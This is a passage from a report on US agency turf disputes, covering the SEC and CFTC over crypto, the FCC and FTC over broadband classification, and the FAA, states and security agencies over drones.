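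More lawsuits would probably not have produced a general rule soon. The *Howey* test depends on what a seller promised and what buyers expected, so a ruling on XRP is little guide to the next token, or a ruling on sales in 2014 to sales in 2018. Most defendants settled, and settlements create no precedent. No one asked a court to divide authority over cryptocurrency between the two agencies, as the appeals court had been asked to do for gas futures. Courts decided only whether one agency had power over one company's conduct, and both agencies could have power over the same conduct.

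### Three bills in Congress

In May 2024, the House voted 279 to 136 to pass the Financial Innovation and Technology for the 21st Century Act, or FIT21, which would have divided authority over crypto tokens between the SEC and the CFTC. The CFTC would have regulated a token once its blockchain worked and was decentralized, meaning among other things that no one could control it alone and that neither the issuer nor anyone tied to it held 20% or more of the tokens. Until then, the SEC would have regulated most sales. SEC chairman Gary Gensler objected that the bill would create new gaps in regulation, and the Senate never voted on it.

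Congress settled one part of the field with the GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025. The act covers payment stablecoins, tokens like BUSD that an issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of money. Issuers must hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens. The act declares that stablecoins from approved issuers are neither securities nor commodities, and it puts the issuers under federal and state banking regulators. The SEC and the CFTC thus lost jurisdiction over a product that each had claimed in the Binance cases.

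The CLARITY Act was meant to deal with the rest. The House passed it by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025, according to LeoDex's *CLARITY Act stalls in Senate over ethics demands tied to Trump crypto*. The bill would have treated many blockchain tokens as commodities and required the exchanges that trade them to register with the CFTC. The SEC would have kept powers over fundraising.

The bill needed approval from two Senate committees, because the Agriculture Committee oversees the CFTC and the Banking Committee oversees the SEC. The Agriculture Committee approved its part in January 2026 with no Democratic votes, after an ethics amendment failed along party lines (Fortune, 2026). In May, two Democrats, Ruben Gallego and Angela Alsobrooks, joined every Republican on the Banking Committee in voting to send the bill to the full Senate (Long, 2026).

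On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted on whether to take up the bill. The motion needed 60 votes, and the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress* (2026) lists 49 in favor and 50 against. EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) reported that every Democrat who voted opposed the motion, along with two independents and four Republicans. One of the four, Thom Tillis, switched his vote to no as a procedural move that lets the majority bring the bill back. With his support, the motion would still have been ten votes short.

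Jurisdiction was only one of the issues that divided senators. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes a controversy over giving most of the oversight to the CFTC, by far the smaller agency. Critics saw that as the industry's way of avoiding close scrutiny, which the industry denied. The dispute was mainly about how strict the rules should be and only secondarily about who would write them. The heads of the two agencies were not fighting over the bill.

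The president's income from crypto was a bigger obstacle. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, complained that nothing in the negotiations would stop Trump from making "his next 1.4 billion dollars on crypto scams". Gallego and Alsobrooks, whose votes the bill's supporters most needed to keep, told NOTUS that they would not back it on the floor without a concrete ethics rule (*Senate Punts Crypto Bill, But Regulation Fight Likely Before Midterms*). Republicans offered a draft in July to stop elected officials from profiting, but skeptics found large loopholes in it, according to Fortune (2026). The White House proposed further language just before the vote, but it won over no Democrats.

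Separately, banks objected to the "rewards" that exchanges wanted to pay for holding stablecoins. The GENIUS Act bars issuers from paying interest on stablecoins, but banks feared losing deposits to the exchanges' rewards. Alsobrooks and Tillis negotiated a compromise, which The Block (2026) describes as ending a months-long dispute. But the three Republicans other than Tillis who voted no were still worried about lending by community banks, according to *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026), a hostile account of the industry's campaign. Steptoe, a law firm, lists both issues among the main causes of delay, along with combining the two committees' texts.

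### The memorandum of March 2026

While the bill was stuck, SEC chairman Paul Atkins and CFTC chairman Michael Selig signed a memorandum of understanding between their agencies on 11 March 2026. It replaced one from July 2018, which mainly covered sharing information about swaps, and reaffirmed a 2004 agreement on single-stock futures.

In the first clause of Article II, the agencies make their main promise, to reject a "turf war" mentality, and set the main limit, that nothing in the agreement "alters, expands, or limits" the jurisdiction of either. In the next clause, they recognize the importance of fair notice and of not regulating through enforcement, a criticism of how both agencies had behaved before 2025.

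In Article III, which contains the policy, the agencies commit to the "minimum effective dose" of regulation and promise to find a way for one company to offer securities, derivatives and crypto on a single platform, or "super-app". This would remove the obstacle that had made it impractical for crypto exchanges to register with the SEC. The idea is that meeting one agency's requirements should count toward the other's where the results are comparable, as Atkins explained in a speech that Berger, Fallon and colleagues quote. Under the article's final clause, the MOU creates no legally binding obligations and gives outsiders no right to challenge anything done under it.

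The procedures are more ordinary. According to the SEC's summary, staff will "endeavor" to meet regularly and warn each other about upcoming issues, and the agencies will share data on request and train each other's employees. Under Article V, if a company is due for an inspection by both agencies, they will consider doing it together. Foley & Lardner lists the firms covered, which are mostly companies that do similar business under both laws, such as stockbrokers that are also futures brokers.

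The part on enforcement is the most relevant to the old dispute. The agencies say they will look for overlapping jurisdiction at the start of an investigation, then consult on charges, penalties, the order of filing and what to tell the public. If they had done this in 2023, they would have discussed BUSD before suing Binance. But neither agency would have had to change its position, and the SEC could still have filed its claim. The agencies also plan to use compatible data for market surveillance and to coordinate their purchases of blockchain records.

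None of this gives the CFTC power over spot exchanges or removes the SEC's authority over tokens. Either change would require an act of Congress, as the Shad-Johnson accord did.

The MOU listed joint definitions first among its priorities, and the agencies issued one six days later. On 17 March the SEC published an interpretation of how securities law applies to different types of crypto assets and transactions. The CFTC joined it and said it would administer its own statute consistently with the SEC's reading. This went further than the MOU because it committed both agencies to the same view of which tokens are securities. Companies can use the interpretation to learn what the regulators think, but judges do not have to follow it.

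### Quiet since September

After the Senate vote, the agencies continued making rules without Congress. By early October, they were advancing rules that offered clearer paths for derivatives and crypto market infrastructure, according to *CFTC, SEC Crypto Rules Advance as Spot Market Gap Persists* (Smith, 2026). Exchanges where people buy tokens directly still had no complete federal regime. In December 2025, the CFTC began letting futures exchanges list spot tokens under its supervision, but no law requires other exchanges to operate under that supervision. Most of them operate under state money-transfer licenses and federal rules against money laundering, neither of which was written for exchanges.

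The collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in November 2022 illustrates the risk. FTX had used customers' deposits to cover its sister company's trading, and about $8 billion was missing. One of its American subsidiaries, LedgerX, traded derivatives under CFTC supervision, kept its customers' money separate and stayed solvent. The comparison is imperfect because the main exchange was in the Bahamas, where an American licensing law might not have reached it. Still, the CLARITY Act included custody rules like those LedgerX followed, and Senator Cynthia Lummis, one of the act's chief supporters, accused Democrats in October of voting those rules down.

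Banking regulators also made decisions that Congress had not. In October the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, dropped its proposed limits on stablecoin rewards. The decision annoyed the banks' trade association.

The conflict is arguably over. The SEC has given up most of what it claimed before 2025. Both agencies have signed the same interpretation, and companies are building businesses that rely on it. A future SEC that changed course would have trouble punishing firms for conduct the agency had publicly approved.

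But agreement between the SEC and the CFTC depends heavily on who holds office. Berger and colleagues point out that Selig was the CFTC's only commissioner at the time of the MOU, so on that side it reflects one person's views. The president now has far more control over both commissions and can easily impose an agreement that a successor could just as easily reverse. PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026) raises the same problem for banks and payment firms, which have to decide how much to invest under rules that a new administration or a court could undo.

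Courts are the less predictable threat. After *Loper Bright*, judges don't have to defer to the agencies' joint reading of *Howey*, and people who lose money on a token can sue its seller under securities law even if the SEC disagrees. States can also enforce their own securities laws. In April 2025, two months after the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, Oregon's attorney general sued the company over many of the same practices.

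The dispute is therefore quiet but not settled. It began formally in July 2017, when the SEC claimed jurisdiction over tokens that the CFTC had already declared commodities. The interim settlement, the interpretation of March 2026, came eight years and almost eight months later. The only durable settlement covers payment stablecoins, under the GENIUS Act, which takes effect on 18 January 2027. The Senate had not voted again on the CLARITY Act by 1 December, and if the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to start over in both houses.

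## Broadband: the FCC and the FTC, 1998 to 2025

A crypto token can be both a security and a commodity, so two agencies can claim it. Congress tried to avoid that problem in communications law by putting services that carry data and services that do more with it into separate legal categories. The category largely determines whether the FCC or the FTC polices the seller. Internet access did not clearly belong in either category, and the FCC chose one, then reversed itself three times.

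### How one definition picks the agency

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 created the two categories. A company sells a "telecommunications service" if it carries information between points the customer chooses, without changing it, as a telephone line does. It sells an "information service" if it offers "a capability" for doing things such as storing, processing or retrieving information over such a line. The latest ruling on broadband, the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), reduces the difference to whether the service manipulates data.

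A company that sells a telecommunications service is a common carrier. Like a railroad, it has to serve the public on fair terms, and the FCC can require "just and reasonable" prices and forbid discrimination between customers. The FCC may not treat a company as a common carrier for selling an information service, so the agency has little power over such services.

A 1914 law lets the FTC sue most companies over unfair or deceptive practices, but it exempts "common carriers subject to the Acts to regulate commerce". Congress did not want the FTC to regulate railroads, which already had their own commission. In 1938 Congress extended the exemption to carriers under the FCC's statute. According to the FCC's *Brief of the Federal Communications Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2017), an AT&T vice president had proposed the extension in 1936 because he feared that the two agencies would make conflicting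 demands on telephone companies.

If broadband is a telecommunications service, the FCC can regulate providers closely and the FTC cannot act. If it is an information service, the FTC can act and the FCC can do little beyond requiring disclosure.

Most of the fighting was about net neutrality, the principle that a provider should not block or slow lawful websites and applications, or favor some over others. Supporters wanted the FCC to adopt a rule requiring providers to follow it. The FTC had no such rule, and its main recourse was to sue a provider for breaking its promises.

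### Seven decisions by the FCC

| Year | FCC majority | Decision | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Democratic | Internet access is an information service | No ruling |
| 2002 | Republican | Cable broadband is an information service | Upheld in *Brand X* (2005) |
| 2008 | Republican | Comcast must stop slowing file-sharing | Overturned in *Comcast* (2010) |
| 2010 | Democratic | Net neutrality rules, with no change of category | Mostly overturned in *Verizon* (2014) |
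| 2015 | Democratic | Broadband is a telecommunications service, with net neutrality rules | Upheld in *U.S. Telecom* (2016) |
| 2017 | Republican | Broadband is an information service | Mostly upheld in *Mozilla* (2019) |
| 2024 | Democratic | Broadband is a telecommunications service, with net neutrality rules | Overturned by the Sixth Circuit (2025) |

In 1998 most people dialed an internet company over a telephone line owned by another company, so the FCC could treat the line and the internet access as separate services. That year it classified DSL, a faster way of sending data over telephone wires, as a telecommunications service because it considered only the line. Cable companies sold the wire and the internet access together, and in 2002 the FCC classified the package as a single information service.

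A federal appeals court in California had already held that cable broadband was partly a telecommunications service, but in *Brand X* the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's contrary reading. The case depended on whether a cable company "offers" transmission when it sells internet access. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, compared the company to a car dealer, who offers cars but does not separately offer engines. Justice Scalia replied in dissent that a pizzeria that delivers does offer delivery. The majority found the statute ambiguous, so under *Chevron* the FCC could choose how to read it. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) notes that the Court also left the FCC free to change its position later if the agency justified the change.

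At first the FCC tried to protect net neutrality without reclassifying broadband. It issued voluntary guidelines in 2005 and, as Mondaq's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* recounts, tried three years later to enforce them against Comcast, which had secretly slowed file-sharing traffic. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, ruled that the FCC lacked the power to do so. The FCC's 2010 rules then failed in *Verizon* because they treated companies as common carriers after the FCC itself had said they were not. After that, the FCC could protect net neutrality only by reclassifying broadband.

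The Democratic majority took that route in February 2015, and a Republican majority reversed the decision in December 2017, both by three votes to two. The D.C. Circuit upheld both decisions under *Chevron*, without saying which reading of the statute was correct. An election could therefore change the law on broadband without Congress amending the statute.

The Federalist Society essay *The Sixth Circuit Stays the FCC's Latest Net Neutrality Flip-Flop* links the changes in broadband's legal category to which party controlled the FCC. That describes the period after 2015 well, but earlier commissions agreed on the category regardless of party, and a Republican FCC tried to discipline Comcast.

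### AT&T's unlimited plan

AT&T was the iPhone's only American carrier when Apple launched it in 2007, and it sold iPhone customers "unlimited" data for a flat monthly price. In 2010 it stopped offering the plan to new customers but let existing ones keep it. A year later it began slowing those customers' connections for the rest of the month once they passed a set limit, whether or not the network was busy. The FTC sued in October 2014, alleging that AT&T had not properly told customers about the slowdowns.

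AT&T asked the court to dismiss the case. It sold telephone calls, which were a common-carrier service, and mobile data, which was not yet one. It argued that the exemption depended on a company's status, so selling any common-carrier service exempted the whole company from FTC authority. The FTC argued that the exemption depended on the activity and covered only the telephone business.

While the trial judge was considering this, the FCC reclassified broadband, including mobile data. AT&T then argued that the FTC had lost authority even over the company's earlier conduct. The judge rejected both of AT&T's arguments. In June 2015 the FCC opened its own case over the slowdowns and proposed a $100 million fine for breaking a disclosure rule.

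In August 2016 three judges of the Ninth Circuit ruled for AT&T. Judge Clifton (2016), in *Federal Trade Commission v. AT&T Mobility LLC*, pointed out that the exemption refers to carriers and does not mention their activities. The same sentence exempts banks, and the FTC accepted that banks were exempt altogether. It also exempts meatpackers, but only "insofar as" they are subject to the meatpacking law. Clifton reasoned that Congress knew how to write a partial exemption and had not written one for carriers.

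This reading could revive a problem that Congress had tried to fix in the meatpacking clause. Congress added "insofar as" to that clause in 1958, after a House report complained that large grocery chains had escaped FTC oversight by owning a stake of 20% or more in packinghouses. In October 2016 the FTC warned that companies might now buy a carrier to escape its oversight, as Techdirt's *FTC Warns AT&T Court Victory On Throttling Could Screw Consumers For Decades* (2016) reported. Clifton had said that AT&T's carrier status did not come from acquiring a minor business, but his reading of the exemption set no minimum size for the carrier business.

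### What nobody could regulate

The FTC asked a larger panel of the court to rehear the case, saying the ruling would leave "no federal agency" able to protect millions of consumers, according to Next TV's *FTC Challenges Court Rejection of AT&T Throttling Action*. The activities most likely to go unregulated were those that phone companies had added to their telephone business, such as websites, video and home security. The FCC had little or no power over many of them because they were not common-carrier services, and under the ruling the FTC had none if the seller was a carrier. The FCC supported the request. Its filing mentioned privacy on websites owned by broadband providers, which the FCC's planned privacy rules would not cover, according to Next TV's *FCC Backs FTC's Challenge to Ninth Circuit Ruling*.

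Those rules were part of the FCC's plan to fill the gap in oversight left by the FTC. Adopted in October 2016, they would have required providers to get permission before using sensitive data such as browsing history. In the spring of 2017 Congress canceled them under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each house cancel a recent rule if the president agrees. The act also bars the agency from issuing a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. Kelley Drye's *FTC Highlights Deep-Sixing of FCC Privacy Rules* reported that the FTC promptly told the Ninth Circuit that the FCC's rules could no longer narrow the gap.

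Supporters of the repeal wanted the FTC to oversee broadband privacy again, but it could not because broadband was still a common-carrier service. For more than a year, providers had only a general statutory duty to protect customers' information, which the FCC could enforce case by case.

The new Republican leadership of the FCC planned to reclassify broadband, which would normally have restored the FTC's authority over it. In May 2017 the FCC's lawyers told the court that, under Clifton's reading, the FTC would still have no authority over AT&T's broadband business after reclassification, because the company would still sell telephone service, which had always made it a common carrier. They called the result a "regulatory no man's land" and added that "the law does not dance to AT&T's whims". The brief also disclosed that the FCC had taken no further action in its own case against AT&T.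 A majority of the commissioners then in office had opposed bringing that case.

AT&T thus nearly escaped enforcement by both agencies over its slowdowns. The FTC's case was on appeal and the FCC's had stalled. Even if the FCC had revived its case, it could not have sought refunds for customers and could have penalized only the previous year's conduct.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. AT&T Mobility LLC*, Chief Judge Thomas (2017) granted the rehearing on 9 May 2017 and barred courts in the circuit from citing the panel's decision, then a little over eight months old, as precedent. In February 2018 the larger panel ruled for the FTC. In *FTC v. AT&T Mobility LLC*, Judge McKeown (2018) examined what "common carrier" meant in 1914. Railroads of that era also ran amusement parks and bowling alleys, and courts regulated them as carriers only when they were acting as carriers. The congressman who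 managed the FTC bill in the House had said that the FTC should have authority over a railroad's other work.

Both agencies had urged this reading, and McKeown gave their shared view some weight without relying on *Chevron*. She added that overlap between agencies, or "two cops on the beat", was "nothing unusual" in American government. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Ninth Circuit Upholds FTC Authority* (2018) argues that the decision closed a potential gap that mattered more than the slowdowns themselves. Kelley Drye's *Support for FTC Jurisdiction Over Broadband* reports that the heads of both agencies welcomed the decision. AT&T settled in 2019 for $60 million.

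The FCC and the FTC were on the same side throughout the case, under both Democratic and Republican leadership. A company's argument about its own status created the gap, and the agencies could not have closed it by agreement because the dispute was over what Congress had meant.

### The 2017 agreement

In December 2017, the FCC voted to repeal its 2015 order and signed a memorandum of understanding with the FTC. National Law Review's *FTC and FCC Enter into MOU For Broadband Enforcement* (2017) describes it as a plan for coordinating consumer protection and enforcement. The FCC would check that providers published their network practices, as the repeal order required. The FTC would act against unfair or deceptive conduct, including false statements in those disclosures. The agencies would share complaints and expertise.

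The FTC's power over broadband came from the new classification, and Telecommunications Law Professionals' *FCC & FTC Sign MOU on Internet Freedom Order* (2017) notes that the MOU would start only when the order appeared in the Federal Register. That power also depended on the AT&T case, which was still undecided when the agencies signed. If the larger panel had agreed with Clifton, the FTC would have lacked the power to do its work under the MOU against many of the largest providers in the West.

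Under this arrangement, the FTC could enforce providers' promises more easily than net neutrality itself. If a provider promised not to slow rival video services and then slowed them, the FTC could sue for deception. If the provider openly announced the practice, the FTC would have to prove that it was unfair or violated antitrust law, which is much harder.

### The states fill in

California responded in 2018 with a law that banned blocking, slowing and paid priority. The FCC had tried to prevent this by declaring in its 2017 order that states could not impose rules it had repealed. In *Mozilla* the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the order but struck down that declaration, because the FCC had not identified any legal authority for a blanket ban on such state rules.

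Trade groups for internet providers sued anyway, arguing that California's law conflicted with federal policy. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument in January 2022, in *ACA Connects v. Bonta*. The FCC had given up its own power to impose net neutrality when it classified broadband as an information service, and the judges held that an agency without the power to regulate could not stop a state from regulating. The trade groups dropped the case that May. In 2024 another appeals court used similar reasoning to uphold a New York law that makes providers offer low-income households broadband for $15 a month.

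Providers had won less than they wanted, because the classification that freed them from federal common-carrier rules also weakened their best defense against state rules. *No More Deference* considered it unlikely that the FCC could displace the state laws.

The industry has kept seeking preemption of state rules. Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs* reports that a cable group argued the FCC could bar states from regulating broadband prices as part of new rules on speeding up construction. A Minneapolis suburb in a dispute with a provider argued the opposite, citing rulings that broadband is not a telecommunications service, according to Law360's *Bid For FCC Preemption 'Dead On Arrival,' Minn. City Says*. Federal money may put more pressure on states than preemption does. Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits* reports that California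 accepted $1.8 billion from a federal broadband program but told the agency running it that the state did not have to stop enforcing its net neutrality law.

### The Sixth Circuit chooses a reading

Democrats regained a majority on the FCC only in September 2023, and in April 2024 they made broadband a telecommunications service again. Four days later, officials of the two agencies signed the *Safeguarding and Securing the Open Internet FCC-FTC Memorandum of Understanding*, which was to cancel the 2017 agreement on the day the FCC's order took effect. The FTC said it would keep its power over carriers' other activities. Industry groups challenged the order in several appeals courts, a judicial panel assigned the case to the Sixth Circuit in Ohio, and judges there suspended the order before its start date, so neither it nor the memorandum ever took effect.

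By then the Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, so a three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit had to decide for itself which category fits broadband. The FCC argued that a provider only carries data, and that companies like Netflix and Google supply the information services. On 2 January 2025 the panel unanimously disagreed. The judges reasoned that, under the statute, a company provides an information service if it offers the "capability" of retrieving information, and that a broadband provider does this by connecting its customers to Netflix's servers. They also pointed out that in 1980, well before Congress wrote the definitions, the FCC had separated "basic" transmission from "enhanced" services that let users interact with stored data.

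The FCC objected that telephone service would then be an information service too, since callers also get information from each other. The court answered that a telephone company only transmits what callers say, while "information" in the statute means something recorded, such as data on a computer. This answer is less convincing for the dial-up era, when an ordinary telephone line also connected callers to stored data and nobody called it an information service. The court explained that the telephone company then supplied the line and a different company usually supplied the internet access.

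For mobile broadband, the court also considered whether the service connects with "the public switched network". It held that Congress meant the ten-digit telephone system when it wrote those words in 1993. A future FCC that wanted to regulate mobile providers as common carriers would have to overcome both parts of the ruling.

### Will it last?

The main reason to think so is the end of deference, which Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* treats as central to the case. A new FCC majority can no longer change the answer by itself. Because the judges thought the text was plain, they did not decide whether net neutrality was also a "major question" that Congress had to address explicitly. An FCC that tried again would face that objection too, and the Supreme Court now includes Brett Kavanaugh, who argued against the 2015 order in a dissent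 as a D.C. Circuit judge.

However, the ruling binds lower courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The full Sixth Circuit refused to rehear the case in March 2025. Law360's *In re: MCP No. 185* reports that public interest groups decided in August not to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling, though they called it "spectacularly wrong". This avoided a likely defeat that would have applied nationwide, and it left other appeals courts free to disagree.

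The Sixth Circuit's reasoning could also help a future FCC. The industry had argued that *Brand X* settled the matter, since *Loper Bright* left earlier rulings in place. The judges replied that *Brand X* had approved only one order, from 2002, and that courts could consider a new order afresh. Another appeals court could apply that reasoning and approve a future order that the Sixth Circuit would reject.

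Congress could settle the dispute by amending the definitions. The Congressional Research Service lists bills that would have put broadband in either category, but none became law. The ruling will probably stand until one does. An FCC that tries again would have to find a sympathetic appeals court and then defend its win at the Supreme Court.

### The dates and what remains uncovered

The dispute over how to classify broadband dates to 1998, but the FCC and the FTC did not formally clash until 26 February 2015, when the FCC claimed jurisdiction over broadband and shut the FTC out. The agencies reached an interim settlement less than nine months later, in November 2015. Their memorandum of understanding left broadband with the FCC and confirmed that the FTC could still pursue carriers over their other activities.

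The durable settlement is harder to date. Broadband has been an information service without a break since June 2018, when the repeal took effect. That classification outlasted the change of president in 2021 only because the Democrats had no majority on the FCC for more than two years, and they voted to undo it soon after they got one. The ruling of January 2025, nine years and ten months after the dispute began, is a better end point, though it has not yet been tested under an administration that disagrees with it.

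No federal rule now stops a broadband provider from openly slowing or blocking a lawful website, though some states forbid it. Privacy is better protected, because the FTC can pursue deceptive or unfair uses of data. Even so, *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025), by the privacy group EPIC, called the ruling a significant blow. EPIC had expected the FCC's order to end the sale of customers' location data without their consent. The FTC is also a weaker substitute for the FCC than it was during the AT&T case, because in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main method of winning refunds in court. McKeown had cited refunds as an advantage the FTC had over the FCC.

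## Drones: the FAA, the states and the security agencies, 2007 to 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the part of the Transportation Department that writes safety rules for American airspace, has power over "aircraft", and the legal definition of that word is broad enough to include a small drone. That definition settled who regulates drone safety, whereas broadband stayed in dispute for a decade because judges could read the definition of an information service either way. The definition of aircraft did not settle whether cities and states can restrict flights close to the ground, or who can jam or shoot down a drone that looks dangerous.

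### Is a small drone an aircraft?

For decades the FAA left model planes mostly unregulated. In 1981 it published voluntary guidelines asking hobbyists to stay below 400 feet and away from populated areas. By 2007 some companies were flying drones commercially under the same guidelines. That year the FAA told them to stop in a policy notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System*. Nobody could fly a drone without specific authority, which for a company meant an airworthiness certificate. The FAA was issuing only experimental certificates, which did not allow flights for pay, and it had issued just five. In effect, the agency had banned commercial drones without following the procedure for a binding rule.

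The first serious test was the case of Raphael Pirker, who flew a small remote-controlled plane around the University of Virginia in October 2011 to film the campus for a paying client. The FAA alleged that he flew the plane through a tunnel carrying traffic, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person on a sidewalk, who had to dodge. In June 2013 the agency ordered him to pay $10,000 for operating an aircraft carelessly or recklessly.

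Pirker appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency that reviews FAA penalties. On 6 March 2014 one of its judges, Patrick Geraghty, threw out the fine. He reasoned that the FAA had always treated model aircraft as a separate class, outside the rules for aircraft. He wrote that the FAA's reading of its rules would apply them even to someone who threw a paper plane.

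The NTSB reversed him in November in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), relying on the statute, which defines an aircraft as "any contrivance" that people make or use for flight. It admitted that the definition was broad but found nothing in it that required a pilot aboard. Congress had even covered devices "hereafter invented" in the original 1958 version. The FAA could choose not to pursue harmless flights without giving up its power over them. The board sent the case back for a hearing on whether the flying had been reckless, and Pirker settled for $1,100 two months later.

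The board held only that the rule against reckless flying applied to drones. It did not decide whether the FAA could ban paid flights through a policy notice. That question stopped mattering in August 2016, when a regulation for drones under 55 pounds took effect. It allowed companies to fly them without an airworthiness certificate by day, within sight and generally below 400 feet.

### The hobbyists' exemption

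In 2012 Congress told the FAA to bring drones into the national airspace but barred it from issuing "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The exemption covered hobbyists who flew purely for recreation, followed a national club's safety guidelines, gave way to planes with pilots and warned any airport within five miles. In December 2015 the FAA nonetheless required hobbyists to register their drones.

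John Taylor, a hobbyist, challenged the registration requirement in the D.C. Circuit. In May 2017 the court ruled in *Taylor v. Huerta* that Congress had forbidden this kind of rule. Judge Brett Kavanaugh accepted that registration might make flying safer, but wrote that "we must follow the statute as written" and left it to Congress to decide whether to change the law (quoted in *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*, by Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation).

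Congress restored the registration rule within seven months, through a provision in the annual defense bill that became law on 12 December 2017. By then Taylor, acting as his own lawyer, was also challenging the 2016 rule, arguing that the FAA had no power over any recreational model aircraft. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018), noting that the 2012 law itself defined a model aircraft as a kind of unmanned aircraft. The FAA had not asked for *Chevron* deference and the judges did not give any, so the ruling does not depend on that doctrine, which has since been overruled. In October 2018 Congress repealed the exemption for hobbyists, though hobbyists still fly under lighter rules than companies do.

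### Newton's ordinance

A drone can bother people on the ground without endangering a plane. In December 2016 the city council of Newton, outside Boston, passed an ordinance mainly to protect residents' privacy. Owners had to register every drone with the city clerk and keep it in sight. They needed permission to fly over city land at any height, or over private land below 400 feet. The ordinance also banned using drones for surveillance. Violators faced a $50 fine after one warning.

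Michael Singer, a doctor and FAA-certified drone pilot who lived in Newton, sued, arguing that federal law preempted four of the provisions. Federal law can preempt a local rule either by barring all local rules on the subject or by conflicting with that particular rule. In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), Judge William Young of the federal district court in Massachusetts found that federal law did not bar all local drone rules, because the FAA expected states and cities to make some. But he struck down all four provisions because they conflicted with federal law.

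Federal rules kept drones below 400 feet, and Newton required the landowner's consent to fly there. The permission requirements failed because the two rules together amounted to a ban, and Congress had told the FAA to integrate drones into the airspace. The line-of-sight provision failed because it dealt with how to fly safely, which is the FAA's job.

Newton argued that it could register hobbyists' drones because *Taylor v. Huerta* had stopped the FAA from doing so four months earlier. Young replied that the FAA had declared federal registration exclusive, and that Newton wanted to register every drone, including those the FAA could still register.

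Singer had not challenged the ban on surveillance, so it stood. Newton appealed but later asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Rupprecht Law. The ruling therefore remains a single trial judge's decision, which no other court has to follow. The judge also relied partly on an FAA fact sheet, deferring to it under a doctrine that the Supreme Court narrowed in 2019.

In that December 2015 fact sheet, the FAA divided power by subject. It said land use, zoning, privacy, trespass and police operations generally belonged to states and cities, but it wanted to be consulted on local drone bans and on local rules about altitude or flight paths. These categories overlap, because a rule against trespassing by drone also restricts where drones can fly.

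Property law does not resolve this. In 1946 the Supreme Court ruled for a farmer whose chickens had died of fright under low military flights. It held that landowners control the air they can use above their land, but did not set how high that control extends. A 2017 Senate bill to protect reasonable local limits on drones below 200 feet never became law.

Narrower state laws have fared better in court than Newton's. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit upheld a Texas law that restricts drone surveillance of private property and low flights over places such as prisons and stadiums. The court rejected the argument that the FAA's rules displaced the Texas law, partly because federal law leaves room for states to protect privacy.

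### Why privacy found no federal owner

In 2012 the privacy group EPIC, with more than 100 other organizations and experts, asked the FAA to write privacy rules for drones. The FAA refused in 2014, saying that privacy was not an immediate safety concern. It also left privacy out of its proposed small-drone rule, *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2015). EPIC challenged the proposal in the D.C. Circuit. The court dismissed that case and a later one against the final rule on procedural grounds, so no judge decided whether the 2012 law had required the FAA to address privacy.

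In February 2015, President Obama directed the Commerce Department to address drone privacy. Its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) was to bring companies and advocacy groups together to agree on guidelines. The guidelines, finished in May 2016, asked operators to give people notice of filming where practical, to avoid recording where people reasonably expect privacy, and to delete personal data they no longer needed. Amazon and other companies supported the guidelines, but they were voluntary, and NTIA could not punish drone operators who ignored them.

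No agency was an obvious candidate to do more about drone privacy. The FAA's statute is about safety and the efficient use of airspace. The FTC can sue a company that deceives its customers, but it has little power over a neighbor with a camera drone. States already had laws on trespass and voyeurism, so the FAA could reasonably say that victims had legal recourse. Regulating privacy would also have brought the FAA controversy and work outside its expertise. This fits Gersen's finding that agencies sometimes prefer to stay out of a field.

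Congress could have assigned the job to someone but did not. This left a federal gap, so people's protection depends on where they live. One can argue that this is a failure or that it is a sensible division of labor, and the same disagreement runs through the current fight over preempting state AI laws.

### Who can bring down a drone

As a side effect of the FAA's victory over Pirker, shooting down a drone may be a federal crime, because drones count as aircraft and federal law prohibits destroying aircraft. Gentler methods may also be illegal. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that intercepting a drone's signals may violate wiretap law and that hacking its controls may violate computer fraud law.

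In October 2018, in the same law that ended the hobbyists' exemption, Congress exempted the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security from these laws so they could track, jam, seize or destroy drones that threatened certain facilities. The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* requires them to coordinate with the FAA when their actions might affect aviation safety. The Pentagon has a similar power under another section of the Code.

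Congress set the 2018 power to expire after four years, then repeatedly extended it for short periods. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code list nine extensions between December 2022 and March 2025, one of them for only five weeks. Lawmakers agreed on preserving the power but not on widening it, and seven House and Senate committees had a stake in the subject. The power lapsed on 30 September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Blocks Extension of Drone Fighting Authority* (2025) reported that it had still not been restored a month later, during a government shutdown.

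State and local police had never had the power to disable drones. In August 2020 four federal agencies, including the FAA and the FCC, warned them that doing so could break federal law. Congress resolved both problems on 18 December 2025 with the SAFER SKIES Act, part of another annual defense bill. The act gave the federal departments their power until September 2031 and let trained state and local police and prison officers use similar methods until the end of 2031.

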